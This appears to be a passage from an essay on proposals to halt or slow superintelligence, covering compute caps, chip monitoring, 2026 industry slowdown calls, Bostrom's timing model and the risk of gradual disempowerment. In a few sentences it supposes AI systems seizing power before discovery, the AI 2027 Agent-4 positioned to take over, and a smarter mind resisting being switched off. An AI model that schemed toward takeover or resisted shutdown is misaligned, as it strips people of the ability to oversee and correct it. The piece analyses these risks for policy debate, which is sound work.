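The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would regulate training, the process that gives a model its abilities, by counting the arithmetic operations involved:

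- Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would need neither.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Aguirre's suggested cap is a thousand times higher than this limit.

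The coalition would also have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By Aguirre's rough figures, they could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. So a small group could secretly do some training that requires approval, but would struggle to break the main ban.

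Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would monitor their use. Aguirre describes how new chips could help. A chip that answers a signed message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because light can't travel further than that and back in that time. Chips could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence.

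The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to stop.

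If a country broke the rules, members would respond with diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then whatever other measures they chose to disrupt its project. The agreement would need to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, another country would catch up in a couple of years. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

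They would lift the halt once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on how to align a superintelligence. The world would also need controls on misuse and a carefully monitored joint project to build the superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. But if the halt ended when alignment was solved, people would face the prospect of honest, capable machines running everything, with no better idea of what to do about it. To protect human agency, a halt would need to last until people had also decided what the machines could not take over. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement that comes closer to this, because it calls for "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus on safety.

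### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to control the pace of their most advanced work. Altman quickly agreed and Musk was supportive, but President Trump was sceptical, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. On 25 September, after the leaders met, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, neither of which limits what anyone may build.

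On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, or longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Smaller research projects would continue and make up some of the lost time. He also asked Congress for laws that would apply to every company. The laws would let regulators forbid companies to train or release models above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. For the first 60 to 90 days, a much stronger model couldn't help build its successors.

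Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed a flexible cap on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Companies could raise it step by step as they proved they could handle each level's risks, starting with the risk that people might not be able to see and understand what a model was doing. They would measure ability by perplexity, which OpenAI had already suggested for pacing development, thezvi reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's uncertainty about what comes next is roughly equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations.

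OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also seems a poor guide to a model's capabilities, because two models could predict text equally well while only one had learned to use tools and work alone for days. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to a company that exceeded the cap.

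OpenAI and Anthropic both propose to approach superintelligence more slowly, not to decline it, although OpenAI says it would give it up rather than lose human control. Critics accuse Anthropic, which had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, of wanting rules that protect it from competitors. That may be a reason to examine its draft laws closely, but a rule that helps Anthropic could still slow everyone down. Ruxandra Teslo, whom thezvi quotes, says that some people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

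### What waiting would cost

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, each week of delay would mean about 1.2 million more deaths. The real number would be lower, since new treatments take time to test and distribute, and Aguirre expects narrower AI to find many of them anyway. But unless narrower AI found all these treatments just as quickly, some people would die because others had decided to wait.

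A halt would also give power to whoever enforced it. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would start as the only members of its governing council, and most of the world's people would have no direct say in it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that it would be far worse for perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence, as they expect without a halt. The comparison is fair if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon. Bostrom warns that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism, and that a short pause could become a permanent ban. He also fears that an exemption for national security would move the work into secret military projects, where the public would have even less influence over it.

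Bostrom has tried to calculate how long people should wait. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence worked well, he supposes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If it went wrong, everyone would die at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life as long as

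(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the machine safer. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if the risk falls by a tenth each year. In the last column, people care 3% less about each year of life than about the year before.

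| Risk if launched today | Best wait | Best wait if later years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

In the second row, the risk that launching kills everyone falls from 20% to 18% during the first year of waiting. But about one person in forty dies that year and loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which cancels out the two-point gain. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting a year removes five points of risk and is clearly worth it. In both cases, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

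Self-government counts for almost nothing in this calculation. Suppose people had no say in anything after the launch, and each year of life were therefore worth half as much to them. With a 20% risk, launching now would still be worth 560 of today's years, compared with 40 for never launching. Never launching would be better only if a year after the launch were worth less than a twenty-eighth of a year now. Anyone who thinks agency matters more than this would have to reject the idea that enough extra years can make up for losing it. The model also leaves out people not yet born, who would inherit the arrangement without having chosen it.

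Bostrom doesn't offer the model as a complete guide to policy. Haggstrom, a mathematician, is 58 and so has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he rejects the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom often favors developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before release, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system. A pause at that stage might be a good way to make the system safer, but it could come too late for people to keep control. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is already in a position to take over while still working inside the company that made it.

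### The case for a deliberate handover

Some people would choose to hand over power because they don't trust humanity with the weapons it will invent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody destroys civilisation, perhaps with an engineered disease. Over a century, the chance would be 39%. If building a superintelligence carried a one-time 10% risk of disaster but otherwise ended the yearly danger, it would be the safer choice for anyone who cared about more than the next 21 years. Bostrom thinks that dangers from other technologies are likely to grow, and that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

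The figures are invented, and a halt would change them. Scher and colleagues expect more advanced AI to make biological weapons easier to develop, so stopping its progress should reduce the yearly risk. The argument also supports only a machine that stops people from destroying one another, not one that sets taxes and runs schools. However, a machine strong enough to disarm every army could take over the schools at any time. Building it would also require trusting the same people who, according to the argument, can't be trusted with dangerous weapons.

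A handover might also slow the pace of change. Machines that shared human values would fear rapid change as much as people do, and they might be better than governments at negotiating a limit. Machines with other aims might also hesitate to build successors that didn't share those aims, although they might hurry to seize power before anyone discovered them. The machines might trust one another more than governments do if they could inspect each other's code, but nobody can yet read a modern AI system's intentions from the billions of numbers that make it up.

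Machines that could negotiate a slowdown after taking charge might also be able to do so as advisers. They could draft the treaty and work out how to detect cheating, while people decided whether to sign it. Handing over control would have an advantage only if people refused good advice or a race left them no time to consider it. But during a race, people would also have the least chance to check the machines before handing over control.

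### Whether narrower machines would erode agency too

A ban on superintelligence wouldn't end the pressure to delegate to AI. Aguirre observes that students already feel they must use AI because other students do, and that artists and programmers fear that rivals who use it will undercut them. He expects people to defer to AI more and more as its advice improves, until they are "not really in charge of much of anything anymore".

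Suppose a county uses forty narrow systems. One decides who gets loans, another diagnoses patients, and others plan lessons, assess taxes and choose which streets the police patrol. Each can do only its own job, but does it better than any resident could. The county has no superintelligence, yet its people may be no more necessary than if it had one. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen under Aguirre's limit, and even under the stricter agreement, which lets people keep using today's models.

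In Kokotajlo's terms, declining to build superintelligence could prevent a large trust handoff without preventing a decision handoff. The lending system can't plan a coup or talk the harbour master into giving up the port. If the residents decided it was ruining the town, they could switch it off without a smarter mind trying to stop them. That is a large advantage over living under even a kind superintelligence, but someone would have to know how to take over the work. If the county's last human loan officer had retired fifteen years earlier, the residents might leave the system running while they looked for someone to teach them.
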